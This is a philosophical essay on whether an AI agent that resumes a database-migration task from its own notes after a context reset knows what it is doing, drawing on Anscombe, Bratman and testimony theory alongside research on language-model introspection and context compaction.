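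### Plans, memory and brief notes

Michael Bratman's theory of planning gives a further reason to think that notes can give an agent this knowledge. For Bratman, the point of an intention is to settle a matter so that one needn't reconsider it at every step. *Memory, Reinforcement Learning, and Temporally Extended Agency* (2026) gives the example of an unpleasant task due before Friday. From Monday to Thursday, a person can leave it until tomorrow, at a growing risk that something will get in the way. Someone who reconsidered the task each morning might put it off every time, yet people do plan such tasks for early in the week and then do them. An agent with 36 batches to copy has even less reason to reconsider before each one whether the shop's records should move at all. If the agent doesn't have to reconsider this because of the list, the list serves the purpose of a plan.

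But a plan has to last from one day to the next, and in people, memory preserves it. Sorgiovanni (2020), in *The Role of Memory in Agential Self-Knowledge*, argues that memory preserves more than information. On what he calls the testimony model, remembering that the speed of sound is 343 metres per second is like hearing it from someone, because the sentence comes to mind and you then accept or reject it. On the judgment model, which he prefers, remembering it normally already involves believing it, as a continuation of your earlier belief.

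He argues that if your physics teacher told you the figure and you recall it today without thinking of her, her word is still your reason for believing it. On the testimony model, your reason would now be that the figure came to mind. That would be strange, because rational people change their reasons only when they lose confidence in the old ones or get better evidence, and neither has happened. If recalling a fact were better evidence than the teacher's word, you could improve your evidence for anything you had learned just by remembering it.

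If memory can preserve a commitment to the truth of something, perhaps it can also preserve a commitment to do something. But Sorgiovanni's argument is about beliefs and human memory. It would apply to the agent's list only if it also held for intentions and written notes.

William Child's *Remembering intentions* (2010) examines a passage of the *Philosophical Investigations* in which Ludwig Wittgenstein compares memory with notes. Somebody interrupts you mid-sentence, and a little later you finish the sentence. Wittgenstein writes that this "is like following out a line of thought from brief notes". He then asks whether you interpret the notes. He admits that other continuations would have been possible, but writes that "I did not choose between interpretations". On his account, you remembered that you were going to say this. He adds that even together, all the details you can recall don't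 show what you intended. They are like a photograph in which only a hand and part of a face are visible, though you feel certain what the whole picture was.

This encourages the view that an agent can resume its work from a few words without treating them as clues. "Copy batch 23" leaves a lot open, yet a competent agent will normally go straight on to the right command. But Wittgenstein uses the notes to explain what remembering is like, and he doesn't argue that they would be enough for someone who had forgotten. He also remarks that many things in the situation and the speaker's earlier thoughts helped the speaker continue the sentence. After a compaction, the agent may keep some of this context, such as the last few steps of the run word for word. After a fresh start, it has only the files, so the comparison gives the view less support.

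### Resuming a job or deciding to do it

Thor Grünbaum doesn't think notes can replace memory here. In *Memory and Commitment to Do*, he describes someone who stops for lunch halfway through assembling Ikea furniture, then carries on without deciding again to assemble it. He argues that remembering what she was doing isn't enough to explain this. If she had only a representation of the task, such as a message from her past self, she would still have to decide whether to act on it. On his view, remembering a commitment means being committed again, as the standing commitment becomes active. Grünbaum applies this argument even to messages stored inside the brain, so his objection isn't limited to written notes. *Memory, Reinforcement Learning, and Temporally Extended Agency* makes a similar argument against theories that treat each step as a new decision and hold that memory supplies only facts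 and values.

If he is right, an agent that reads its list and goes back to work has made a new decision, however quickly. Moran's account has the same limitation. In an exchange that Sorgiovanni reports, Nishi Shah and Velleman pointed out that "Do I believe this?" can mean "Did I believe it already?" or "Do I believe it now that I have thought about it?", and that making up your mind answers only the second question. After a reset, the agent can form the intention to move the records by deciding to, but that decision can't settle whether it intended to move them yesterday.

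But practical knowledge of a present action requires a present intention, however old or new. If Vashti had forgotten about the soufflé, found the bowl of eggs on the counter and decided to finish the job, she would know what she was doing as well as if she had never left the kitchen. Grünbaum's argument therefore applies to resumption, meaning whether the agent is carrying on with the same action. It doesn't affect the adoption of an intention, which is all the agent needs in order to know what it is doing now.

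His prediction that notes will prompt fresh deliberation also fits agents only some of the time. In Woolford and Suzuki's session, agents reopened a settled plan after reading a summary. In Min and Chen's failed runs, an agent more often just followed an entry, as with the movie list, and the problem was too little deliberation.

If the agent reconsidered the move when it read the list, it would be deciding again, but it doesn't have to reconsider the move to differ from Moria. A decision can be up to someone who isn't reconsidering it. A person who plans to go to the gym doesn't ask herself again at the door whether to go, but she would turn back if her child's school rang. An agent that goes straight on to batch 23, but would stop if it learned that the shop had cancelled the move, treats its list much as Bratman thinks people treat their plans.

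Grünbaum argues, in part, that a message from the past is hard to interpret because the reader can't tell whether it expresses a pending intention, one already carried out, or an order meant for somebody else. This is less of a problem for the agent, since ticks mark the finished items and it can see from the standing instructions that the list is its own. Grünbaum could still reply that an entry can be clear without committing anyone to anything.

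Resuming a task may also differ less from deciding on it again than it seems. Setiya holds that knowledge of what one is doing has to be renewed as time passes. Even somebody who keeps her fist clenched must, in effect, keep forming the belief that she is clenching it now. If continuous action already works like this, a reset merely makes the agent renew its belief from a file. Haase objects that Setiya's theory then describes a series of separate beliefs about separate moments and leaves out the single movement they are all about. Anyone who accepts this objection for a clenched fist will find it stronger for a job that the agent keeps resuming from a list.

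### What the agent has already done

Anscombe distinguishes knowing what one is doing from knowing what has been done, and the agent's list contains both. She writes that somebody directing an operation relies on his senses or on reports the whole time, and won't give the next order until he knows that the last one has been carried out. This knowledge is always speculative. Thompson draws the distinction more sharply, saying that practical knowledge exists only while the thing is "NOT done, not PAST". On this reading, the agent can have practical knowledge that it is moving the records, but its knowledge that batch 1 has arrived must be of another kind.

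The false tick shows why. When the agent ran the copy that failed, it knew what it was trying to do, and when the command finished, it assumed the batch had been copied. It could know from its intention what it was doing, but to know that the records had arrived, it would have had to check.

Haase argues that practical knowledge must include part of what the agent has already done. A falling tree has already fallen some of the way, while one that has come loose at the roots but hasn't moved is only going to fall. Likewise, someone who is actually crossing the street, and doesn't merely intend to, has already crossed part of it. If practical knowledge never included any completed part of an action, an agent couldn't use it to tell doing something from being about to do it, and it would only be knowledge of what the agent wants to happen. Haase thinks it doesn't help here to reply that we often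 know a thing without knowing everything that follows from it, because the completed part is what makes the difference between moving and being about to move.

If this is correct, it affects the agent most just after it has read its list. At that point, the only completed parts of the move are the ticked batches, which it knows about from the list. Unless notes can preserve practical knowledge as memory does, the most it knows practically is that it is going to copy batch 23. Once it has copied some records itself, part of the action it is now performing is complete, and "I am moving the records" no longer depends entirely on the ticks. After the next reset, it would depend entirely on them again.

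Even memory may not help with the older batches. Defenders of the boundary can allow that a person who had practical knowledge that she was making dinner may still know an hour later that she was making it. Haase points out that this doesn't mean she knows she made it, since at the time she knew only that it was in progress. Similarly, a perfect record of what the agent intended while it copied 22 batches would not show how many had arrived.

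### Running out of answers to "Why?"

The agent has lost the conversation in which the owner explained the job. It can answer that it is copying batch 23 to move the order records, and it can guess from the rule about Dana that the shop plans to switch its website to the new database. If Dana asks why the shop wants a new database, the agent has no information to answer with. An objector might conclude that the agent doesn't know what it is doing in the way that someone with the whole plan in mind would.

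People often don't know the purpose of a job. A warehouse worker may know that she is loading a lorry without knowing what the customer wants the goods for. People also forget their reasons. Sorgiovanni notes that someone can still believe that Madrid is the capital of Spain after forgetting what first convinced her, and a person can likewise stick to a decision after forgetting the reasons for it. Being asked to do something is also a good reason to do it. So the agent can still know, without these answers, that it is copying batch 23 in order to move the records.

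The loss matters once the work calls for judgement. Suppose batch 23 contains 300 duplicate orders. If the shop needs a complete archive for its accountants, the agent should copy them all, but if it wants clean data for its sales reports, the agent should leave the duplicates out. Practical knowledge as Schwenkler describes it guides the work towards its end, and here the agent doesn't know enough about the end for that, so it ought to ask. It could invent a plausible purpose, such as replacing a database that was too slow, but this would be a guess about the shop and wouldn't explain anything the agent had done so far.

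A line in the notes giving the purpose of the move would mostly fix this. The agent would then have the owner's reason, and if it used that reason to decide what to do about the duplicates, the reason would play the same part in its work as her daughter's breakfast plays in Vashti's.

### What the agent could know about the order records

Suppose the agent can have intentions and beliefs, that it has read its list and sent the command for batch 23, and that the records are now being copied. The views give the following results for four things it might truly say.

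| What the agent might say | Anscombe, as Thompson reads her | Setiya | Paul |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I am copying batch 23" | Practical knowledge | Known in intending it | Inferred from the intention |
| "I am moving the order records" | Practical knowledge, even across gaps | Known in intending it | Inferred from the intention |
| "I will copy batch 36" | Practical knowledge only that it is going to, which leaves room for interruption | Known in deciding, given skill and ability | Inferred, if it usually does what it intends |
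| "I won't switch the traffic before Dana confirms" | Unclear, since no action is under way | Known in intending it | Inferred from the intention |

Velleman's view resembles Setiya's about future actions but differs about present ones. He thinks we normally know beforehand what we are going to do and then see that we have started. On this view, the agent would decide to copy batch 23 and then learn from the tool's output that the copy is running.

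If the copy of batch 23 fails silently, as an earlier one did, the agent's belief that it is copying the batch is false, so it isn't knowledge on any of these views. John McDowell, whom Özaltun quotes, explains that on Anscombe's theory, what the agent says it is doing has to be "true in the ordinary way". "I am moving the order records" would still be true, since a move can be in progress while one step of it goes wrong. "I have copied 22 batches" is already false because of the earlier failure, so neither the agent's intentions nor its list could make it knowledge.

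The rule about Dana is awkward for Thompson because he thinks that intending to do something is already being on the way to doing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises this difficulty with the example of a man who intends not to be hit by a car as he walks home, and asks what action he is in the middle of. Setiya and Paul have less trouble with the rule, since on either of their views the agent can know that it will wait for Dana because it intends to wait. But it can't know from its intention whether she has already confirmed, so it has to read its messages to find out.

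## Did the agent know its project in a different way before the reset?

The agent worked from text both before and after the reset. Just before the reset, it would have said, if asked, that it was moving the order records, and it says the same after reading its list. A language model produces each word by processing the conversation so far, and much of this conversation consisted of commands and comments the agent had written earlier. If that counts as reading notes, the agent was already reading notes before the reset, rather than knowing its project directly.

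### The levelling argument

Call this the levelling argument, because it puts the agent before the reset and the agent after it on the same level. Spelled out, it goes like this:

1. What a model writes next depends on its weights, the text in its context window and an element of chance.
2. The weights contain nothing about this shop's move to a new database.
3. So whatever the agent knows about the move, it gets from the text in its window.
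4. This was as true before the reset as it is now.
5. So the reset changed how much text the agent has to go on, but not the way in which it knows what it is doing.

The argument leaves open whether the agent has practical knowledge of its project, either before or after the reset. Someone who is sure that the agent had such knowledge while it copied batch 22 can conclude that it has it again after reading its list, but someone who thinks that reading can't lead to practical knowledge can conclude that the agent never had any.

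Step 3 is the weak step because there is more than one way to get something from a text. A stranger who opens a diary gets information from it, but a model that has worked on a conversation for two hours has also computed a great deal from it, and the software has stored the results.

### The key-value cache

A model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer computes two lists of numbers for it, a key and a value. The key works roughly like the label on a drawer and the value like the contents. When the model processes a later token, it compares that token with all the earlier keys and draws most on the values whose keys match best. The keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same as the text grows, so the software stores them in a key-value cache instead of recomputing them for every new token.

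In the higher layers, the stored values reflect how the model has interpreted the words in context, and can also reflect what it is about to write. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) gave a model they were testing a document that describes the cache as a second route for information. The first route runs up through the layers, and the cache carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. The document concludes that it is "architecturally incorrect" to claim that language models can't in principle introspect on their earlier internal states.

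After a compaction, the model processes the written summary from scratch and builds new keys and values from it, because the summary doesn't include the earlier cache.

A defender of the levelling argument has a good answer. If a server deletes the cache overnight and the same model processes the same conversation again in the morning, it computes the same keys and values as before, apart from rounding. It would be strange to say that the agent had lost one kind of knowledge overnight and gained another. The cache therefore seems to be part of how the model reads the text, not a second source of information.

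This is right about the overnight case, but only because the whole conversation comes back. A summary is a different text, so the model computes different results from it. The agent's intentions can depend on the text without the agent learning them by consulting a record. A person's intentions presumably depend on her brain and on everything that has happened to her, but she doesn't work them out from her biography.

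So anyone who thinks the reset makes a difference in kind has to show that the stored results include something like an intention, that the model relies on this intention when it says what it is doing, and that reading a summary doesn't restore it. A defender of the levelling argument has to show that a good summary produces states that play the same role, so that the agent loses only detail. Researchers have tested parts of these claims, mostly with single words.

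### "Did you mean to say that?"

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, showed Anthropic's Claude models an ordinary sentence and asked which word came to mind. Lindsey filled in the model's answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" The models typically replied, correctly, that it was an accident.

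Lindsey then changed the model's internal state without changing the text. To represent bread, he recorded the model's internal activity at the end of the request "Tell me about bread" and subtracted its average activity for 100 other words. He added the result to the model's activity while it processed the sentence, before the inserted word. Claude Opus 4.1 then called the word an accident significantly less often, and it made up reasons why the sentence had brought bread to mind.

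The experiment used 50 pairs of sentences and words. As one control, Lindsey planted the state for a different word. Lindsey measured the effect against whichever control had the fewest denials, so merely disturbing the model's state can't explain it. Planting the bread state after the inserted word, while the model processed the question, had no similar effect. The effect appeared only in a certain range of layers and was strongest slightly more than halfway up. Of the nine Claude models Lindsey tested, Opus 4 and 4.1 showed it most clearly, and many of the others showed it more weakly. All nine are now several generations old.

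A model that used only the text would have given the same answer with and without the planted state. Lindsey thinks the models answer partly by checking a stored prediction of what they were going to say. He calls these predictions prior "intentions" because, in its own turn, a model normally outputs what it predicted.

Another explanation, which is harder to exclude, is that the model misread the sentence. The planted state was on the words of the sentence, so the model may have processed the sentence as related to bread and then found "bread" a natural response, without remembering having meant anything. Lindsey checked that the models could still copy out the sentence, which rules out only the crudest misreading. He allows that a model could draw on anything between the raw words and a finished intention.

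Even if Lindsey's interpretation is right, the intention covers only a single word. The agent's intention to move 36 batches has to last through hundreds of commands, and this test doesn't show that a model stores an intention of that size. The related abilities in the same paper are also unreliable. When Lindsey told the models that he might plant a thought and asked whether they noticed one, Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named a planted thought only about 20% of the time, though they almost never reported one that wasn't there.

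### Swapping the stored results

G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, used stored states from real requests rather than planting an artificial one. They asked Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, to think of a food and explain why it found the food interesting, but forced its answer to begin "Haggis is". When then asked whether someone had inserted that beginning, the model usually answered yes, with a probability of between 56% and 99% across five topics of this kind.

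They then replaced the keys and values stored for the user's request with those from a different request, "Describe haggis and explain why you find it interesting". The probability fell below 1% for four of the topics and to 16% for the fifth. They also produced the opposite mistake in all eight topics they tried. When the model had chosen its own topic, swapping in the keys and values of a more specific request led it to report an insertion that had never happened.

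G. and Lindsey take this to show that the model stores an intended topic and compares its answer with it. But the swapped entries belong to the words of the request, and they also contain the information that the user asked about haggis. A model that only looked back at the request would now find a request for haggis and conclude that "Haggis is" was a sensible start. The result is therefore consistent with the levelling argument.

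Another of their findings is better evidence for something like an intention. They gave the model each of the eight open-ended requests 50 times, and it chose the same topic far more often than a version without the later training that turns a model into an assistant. The assistant model had largely made its choice before writing a word, so the choice briefly existed only in its internal states. But the same model would probably make the same choice again if it read the same request.

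The swap worked even when it was made after the model had finished its answer, just before it gave its verdict. So the model seems to make the comparison when someone asks, rather than keeping a record of its own words as it goes. This needn't count against practical knowledge, because people don't keep a running commentary on their actions either, and Anscombe's test is whether they can answer when asked. But G. and Lindsey used short, simple requests, and they point out that an agent's own words alternate with long stretches of tool output. Nobody knows whether the effect holds in those conditions.

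### Replications and doubts

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues avoided one possible confusion by planting a concept only in the cache. They altered the activity of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model while it processed the opening exchange, and stopped before asking whether it detected anything. With no further information, the probability of "yes" rose only from 0.2% to 0.3%. When the model had also read the document about the cache, the probability rose from 0.8% to 39.9%. Stored results can therefore affect what a model later reports about itself. But the same document lowered a larger Llama model's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, so the ability depends heavily on the model and the wording.

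In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the planted-thought experiment in Qwen and Llama models with 821 concepts. The models also detected many planted concepts and gave no false alarms in 80 control runs. However, they often named the wrong concept, and apples were a common guess. A model can apparently detect that something is odd without being able to identify it.

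Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that such models monitor their internal states at all. They added trials that used only the prompt to push the model towards a concept, without directly altering its internal activity. Four open models frequently reported a planted thought in these trials too, even when told to distinguish the prompt's influence from direct changes to their internal activity. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models were responding to general signs that something was unusual.

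That explanation doesn't easily apply to the question about "bread". There, the planted state made the model less suspicious only when it matched the inserted word. But a simple mechanism that checks whether a word fits the activity before it could produce this result, and it needn't represent an intention as an intention. Singh and colleagues make a similar point with an imaginary program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a number passes a threshold. The message would be accurate even though the program wasn't monitoring its own states in any interesting sense.

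Practical knowledge may not require an agent to inspect its own states. Singh and colleagues argue against the idea that a model does this, as if by an inner sense, and they say that other accounts of self-knowledge are easier to satisfy. Anscombe and Moran don't think that people know what they are doing by inspecting their states. If the experiments fail to show inner inspection, the agent might still know its project in the way Anscombe describes.

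Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, found that recent models can sometimes tell their own turns from inserted ones, but that style and stray formatting affect their judgments. This suggests that even without a reset, a model judges its earlier turns partly by how they look, as a reader would.

### Acting as if nothing had been cleared

If a reset takes away internal states that matter, the agent should act differently afterwards. *RECAP* describes a way to measure this and to train the difference away. Two copies of the same model look at the same next step. One has the summary to go on and the other has the history from before the compaction. At each token the agent writes, the software compares the probabilities that the two copies give to the possible next tokens, and it adds up the differences:

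D = Σ KL( p(next token | summary, s) ‖ p(next token | history, s) )

Here s is everything that has happened since the compaction, and the sum runs over the agent's own tokens until the next compaction or the end of the task. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities p departs from another set q:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(v) ln( p(v) / q(v) )

with v running over the possible tokens. Suppose that with the full history the agent would choose batch 23 with a probability of 95% and batch 24 with 5%, while with the summary the figures are 60% and 40%. The divergence is 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.95) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.05), or about 0.56. If the figures were the same, it would be zero.

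Training uses D in two ways. It gives more reward to summaries that lead to less divergence, and after each compaction it also pushes the model, token by token, toward what the copy with the history would have written. Both are added to the ordinary reward for solving the task. In a run with several compactions, the history at the second one already contains the first summary, so the copy with the history doesn't always have the complete record.

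The tests used Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, with a window of 32,000 tokens. Accuracy was 62.8% on a set of difficult search questions, up from 58.2% with training on task success alone, and 51.1% on software repairs, up from 46.8%. The same model trained with a window of 128,000 tokens and no compaction reached 63.8% and 55.5%. The gain on the search questions is only a little larger than the variation between test runs, but the gain on software repairs is clearer.

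Rewarding better summaries without training the later actions lowered accuracy on the search questions by 1.5 points and raised it on software repairs by 1.1 points. The gains were largest when the model learned both to write summaries and to act on them. So how well a summary restores the agent's behaviour depends on the model that reads it as well as on the text. This fits the levelling argument, because a model can learn to get from a short text much of what it would have got from a long one.

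### Is the same behaviour the same intention?

Suppose the training worked perfectly, so that after a compaction the agent always gave each possible output the same probability as it would have with the full history. Its answers to questions are outputs too, so it would give the same reasons when Dana asked "Why?", and it would stop for the same messages. Bratman holds that an intention is what settles an agent's next steps and shields them from reconsideration. If he is right, it is hard to see what intention this agent could be missing.

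*RECAP* measures something much narrower, because it compares probabilities only along the path the agent takes. If nobody cancels the move during the run, D doesn't measure whether the agent would stop if somebody did. Two agents, one moving the shop to a new database and the other making a backup, can also send the same 36 commands and behave differently only after the copying is finished. In other respects the measure is too strict, since it counts "Copying batch 23 now" instead of "Next I'll copy batch 23" as a departure, although the plan is the same.

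In *RECAP*, the resuming model's prompt attributes the earlier work and the summary to "another agent", even though training rewards the model for acting as it would have acted with the whole history.

*Slipstream* (Chen, Pan et al., 2026) checks the plan more directly. The agent keeps working with its full history while a compressor writes the summary. A judge model then compares the summary with the few steps the agent took in the meantime. The judge checks separately whether the summary kept the facts those steps relied on and whether it supports the same plan, because a summary can get every fact right and still change what the agent does next. In one example, an agent had to remove calls to a function from one file but leave them in another. The instruction in the summary was to remove the function "from everywhere", so the agent did, and the tests failed.

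When the judge rejects the summary, the software repairs it before the agent uses it. This raised success rates by 1.3 to 8.8 percentage points over ordinary compaction. In a separate comparison, running the compressor alongside the agent without a judge made little difference to accuracy.

The judge can catch only mistakes that matter within the next few steps. Most of the mistakes in these tests did, and in the programming tasks 88% showed up within three steps. But the agent moving the order records won't need the rule about Dana until it has copied another 14 batches. A summary that left the rule out could easily pass, because an agent busy with batch 23 has no reason to mention her.

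### Between the full history and a summary

OpenAI offers a form of compaction that returns an encrypted item, which carries forward "key prior state and reasoning" and is "not intended to be human-interpretable". The item could be an ordinary summary in words, in which case the levelling argument still applies, since encryption only changes who can read the summary. It could also contain something closer to the model's stored results, so that part of the earlier processing survives the reset. OpenAI's description fits either possibility, and being unreadable to people doesn't by itself make the item an intention.

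Anthropic lets developers keep the most recent turns word for word and summarise only the older ones. If the developer's own code requests the summary, some models can, under certain conditions, also keep the thinking in those recent turns, which is the reasoning the model writes before it answers or acts. If the summary runs automatically at a set length, the developer has to remove the thinking from any turns put back after the summary, or let the service drop it.

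Having its earlier reasoning can affect what the agent knows. Suppose it decided to copy batch 23 in two halves because the table was too large, and the reset came after the first half. From the command alone, it could tell that it had copied some of the records, but it would need the reasoning to know that it meant to copy the rest, and why. Losing such reasoning may be part of why Woolford and Suzuki's agent sometimes dropped its plan even when it kept all its visible words.

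Even if the agent's recent reasoning stays word for word, the model has to compute its cache entries again once a summary replaces the older conversation. In the usual design, the keys and values for a token depend on all the text before it, and that text has changed. This hardly matters for copying the second half of batch 23, because the last few turns contain everything the agent needs. It may matter a good deal for deciding whether to copy the 300 duplicates in that batch, because the answer depends on what the owner said at the very beginning.

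## Is the list testimony from an earlier self?

After the reset, the agent's notes are its only record of what the shop's owner said at the start of the job. The agent is like someone who attended a meeting and wrote the minutes, but now has only the minutes and no memory of the meeting. If the ticks and the rule about Dana give the agent knowledge, perhaps they do so in the same way as a colleague's word.

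Philosophers call it testimony whenever a person believes something because somebody told them, however casually. Barnett's example, in *Is Memory Merely Testimony from One's Former Self?* (2015), is a stranger in Manhattan who tells you that the Museum of Modern Art is on 53rd Street. There are two main explanations of how you can learn this from him, and they have different implications for an agent's notes.

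### A speaker's word as evidence

On the evidence view, you first learn only that the stranger says the museum is on 53rd Street. This is a good reason to believe him if you have grounds to think he is sincere and well informed. Barnett defends a version of this view but leaves open whether those grounds must come from experience or whether people may trust each other by default. Weatherson (2015), in *Memory, Belief and Time*, contrasts such views with transmission theories. On these theories, a hearer who accepts a knowledgeable speaker's word gets the fact itself as evidence, not just the fact that the speaker said it.

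On the evidence view, the value of a tick depends on how likely the tick would be if the batch hadn't arrived. Suppose that one copy in a hundred fails silently. If the agent ticks an item whenever the command finishes, it ticks failed copies too, so the tick leaves the chance that a given batch arrived at 99%. The chance that all 22 arrived is 0.99²², or about 80%. Now suppose that the agent counts the rows before ticking and that the count catches nine failures in ten. The chance that a ticked batch arrived is then

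0.99 / (0.99 + 0.01 × 0.1) ≈ 0.999

and the chance that all 22 did is about 98%. The figures are invented and assume that failures are independent. But they show that after a reset the agent needs to know how it used to tick items, and its list may not include that.

### A speaker's word as an assurance

Defenders of the assurance view, such as Richard Moran and Edward Hinchman, think this leaves out what is special about telling somebody something. If a friend sets off towards 53rd Street, you can infer where she thinks the museum is. If she tells you it's there, she also takes responsibility for being right, and you can complain if she's wrong. Somebody who overhears her can treat what she says as evidence, but she has given her assurance only to you.

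A summary written at a compaction is more like telling someone something than a private diary is, because the model writes it for a reader who will act on it. But whether a language model can take responsibility for what it writes is part of the dispute about whether it has a mind. The evidence view requires only that the writer be reliable, and something without a mind, such as a thermometer, can be reliable.

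### The detective's diary

Barnett's main example is a detective who concludes from his clues that Professor Plum committed a murder. He later tells the chief of police that it was Plum, without going over the clues in his mind. The chief, who hasn't seen the clues, has only the detective's word. Years later, the detective has forgotten the whole case and reads in his old diary that it was Plum.

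Barnett thinks the detective with the diary is now in the same position as the chief. Some philosophers would say that he was already in that position when he reported from memory. Barnett calls this view the diary model of memory. It is much like the testimony model that Sorgiovanni rejects, but adds that the person relies on the general reliability of her memory. Barnett traces the model to Descartes. Its recent defenders include Roderick Chisholm, Richard Feldman and John Pollock.

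Like Sorgiovanni, Barnett objects that such a model gets people's reasons wrong. You have known a close friend's name for years, but most of the time you aren't thinking about it. At those times you don't have the impression of remembering it, so that impression can't be your reason for believing that it is her name. Likewise, the clues are still the detective's reason for suspecting Plum, even while he is thinking about something else. Once he has forgotten the case and read the diary, he has a new belief, and his reason for it is what he wrote there.

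Barnett holds that reasons justify a belief only if they are the reasons for which the person actually has it. Good clues can therefore justify the detective's remembered belief but not the one he gets from the diary. Clues on diary pages he hasn't read don't justify that belief either. The same would apply to a log the agent has on disk but hasn't opened.

### Two ticks that look the same

Barnett's argument against the diary model of memory doesn't apply to reading actual diaries, where he accepts the model. So the model could be right about an agent after a fresh start, which learns about its past by reading, even if it is wrong about human memory.

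Suppose that before the reset, the agent confirmed that the row counts for batch 5 matched in both databases, but skipped this check for batch 6. It ticked both batches on its list. While the result of the check was in its context window, the agent had better reason to believe that batch 5 had arrived than that batch 6 had. After the reset, it has only a tick for each batch and no reason to trust one more than the other.

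Barnett argues that in such a case the two beliefs must be equally justified. In his version, a hearer has two informants, the reliable Sherlock and the unreliable Clouseau, and can't tell which is which. For the ticks, O means "the agent ought to", B5 and B6 mean believing that batches 5 and 6 arrived, and W6 means withholding belief about batch 6.

1. If O(not B6), then O(W6), because anyone who considers the question either believes that the batch arrived or withholds belief.
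2. O(not (B5 and W6)), because the agent has no reason to treat the ticks differently.
3. So O(B5) and O(W6) can't both hold. Together they would require exactly what step 2 forbids.
4. So O(B5) and O(not B6) can't both hold.

This argument doesn't apply to memory, because a person who remembers normally still has her reasons, good or bad. With the count for batch 5 in its context window and none for batch 6, the agent could reasonably have doubted only batch 6. This is true even on Pollock's view, which limits a person's reasons to what she is currently thinking about. He holds that view partly because people can keep only about seven items in mind. A model doesn't have that limit, since it takes its whole window into account at each step.

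Dana could blame the agent for carelessly ticking batch 6 without doing the count and still agree that, after the reset, it was reasonable for the agent to believe its list. Barnett argues similarly that being to blame for a bad diary entry doesn't make someone less justified in believing it later, because the blame doesn't help them tell it from a good one.

If the agent had written "batch 5 copied, row counts match" instead of just ticking the item, it would have more reason to trust the entry. It would still have to trust that it had recorded the counts correctly.

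### Does it matter that the writer was the agent?

Tyler Burge thinks memory can preserve both a belief and its warrant, meaning whatever entitles a person to hold it. Someone who proves a theorem on Monday and uses it on Friday can still rely on the proof without going through it again. Burge thinks testimony can work in a similar way, so that a student could know a theorem from her teacher without her knowledge resting on experience. Barnett cites Anna-Sara Malmgren's objection that the student's basis for believing the theorem seems to be that the teacher said it was true, which she can know only from experience.

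If Burge's view extends to notes, the tick for batch 5 can pass on the warrant that the row count provided, while the tick for batch 6 has none to pass on. Barnett's argument about the two informants targets this sort of view. But Longworth (2021), in *Preserving Reasons*, points out that the argument assumes the hearer doesn't acquire the speaker's reasons. He says it remains a plausible option that a hearer who accepts a knowledgeable speaker's word comes to have those reasons herself, in which case the beliefs about the two batches wouldn't be on a par.

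It is less plausible for a bare tick. If Dana asked how the agent knew that batch 5 had arrived, it could only reply that the item was ticked, because it no longer has the row count. Barnett notes that the reasons people give aren't conclusive evidence of the reasons they have. But if the agent can neither state a reason nor use it to tell batch 5 from batch 6, it is hard to see how the agent has that reason.

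Brian Hedden disagrees with Barnett about memory and takes a more extreme position. On his time-slice view, what it is rational for a person to believe depends only on her current state of mind, and her past beliefs matter to her in the same way as other people's beliefs. The agent's list would then deserve as much trust as one from an equally careful colleague. Both views imply that the agent should not trust the list more just because the agent wrote it.

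Weatherson, who sides with Barnett on memory, discusses a case that seems to support the time-slice view. A coin toss decides whether a traveller called Hugh goes to Shangri La by the mountains or by the sea. If he goes by the sea, Shangri La's guardians will replace his memory of the trip with one of the mountains. Hugh goes by the mountains, so they leave his memory alone. Many philosophers think that when he arrives he should be only 50% confident of his route, because he would have the same apparent memories either way. Weatherson replies that this argument assumes Hugh's evidence is only how things now seem to him, and so leaves out what he learned on the way.

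If an agent with only its list learned that the program saving its files sometimes ticked the wrong item, it couldn't reply that it had known about batch 5 all along. It would have to trust all its ticks less, including the correct ones.

### "You" and "another language model"

Developers describe the writer of a summary in different ways. Anthropic's default compaction prompt, as documented in May 2026, starts with "You have written a partial transcript", and in it Anthropic asks for a summary "so you can continue to make progress towards solving the task". Anthropic thus uses "you" for the agent that did the work, the compressor and the later reader, treating them as one.

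OpenAI's coding agent Codex has an open-source command-line version, according to OpenAI's *Codex Prompting Guide*. The GitHub user sam-saffron-jarvis transcribed its prompts in March 2026 in *Codex Compression (Compaction)*. Codex prompts the model to write a handoff summary "for another LLM that will resume the task". It then adds a notice before the summary, beginning "Another language model started to solve this problem", though the same model writes and reads the summary. Codex uses this notice only with models from other providers, since OpenAI's servers handle compaction for its own models.

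The agent program Hermes has changed the wording of its notice about the summary. In *context_compressor.py* (2026), a file from its March release, the notice tells the agent to use the summary "to continue from where things left off". By October, according to Min and Chen, it told the agent to treat the summary as background reference and not as active instructions.

The summary's position in the conversation can also suggest who wrote it. Codex puts it in a message from the user. Nous Research's *Context Compression and Caching* explains that in Hermes, the software chooses the sender so that the same party doesn't appear twice in a row. The summary can therefore appear as the user's words or the agent's own, depending on the messages around it.

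None of this changes who wrote the summary or how carefully. If the compressor recorded that batch 6 had arrived when it hadn't, the entry is false whichever notice comes before it. On the evidence view, the notice is also testimony, given by the developer about where the summary came from, and it can mislead. An agent that took "another language model" to mean a weaker system might recheck work it had no special reason to doubt. Developers could instead provide information that helps the agent decide what to check. After a user-requested compaction, Codex warns the user that repeated compactions "can cause the model to be less accurate", but the notice to the agent doesn't include this warning.

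The wording can matter more for entries that call for action. Stamping a memo "for information only" cancels any request in it but doesn't make its facts more or less likely to be true. The Hermes notice similarly changes whether the agent should carry out "copy batch 23", but it only describes a tick's status without changing it.

### Believing a report and following an instruction

The agent can believe that batch 22 has arrived, but an unticked item such as "copy batch 23" is closer to an order or a request than to a statement. It is neither true nor false, so the agent can't believe it. Theories of testimony explain how a hearer comes to know that something is true, so they don't apply directly to the 14 unticked items.

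An instruction can still convey information. If a foreman tells a worker to load the next lorry, she can gather that it is empty. In the same way, "Copy batch 23" suggests that the agent hadn't yet copied that batch. This could be false if the reset came after the copy finished but before the agent ticked off the item. The agent might then copy the orders twice because it trusted what the entry implied.

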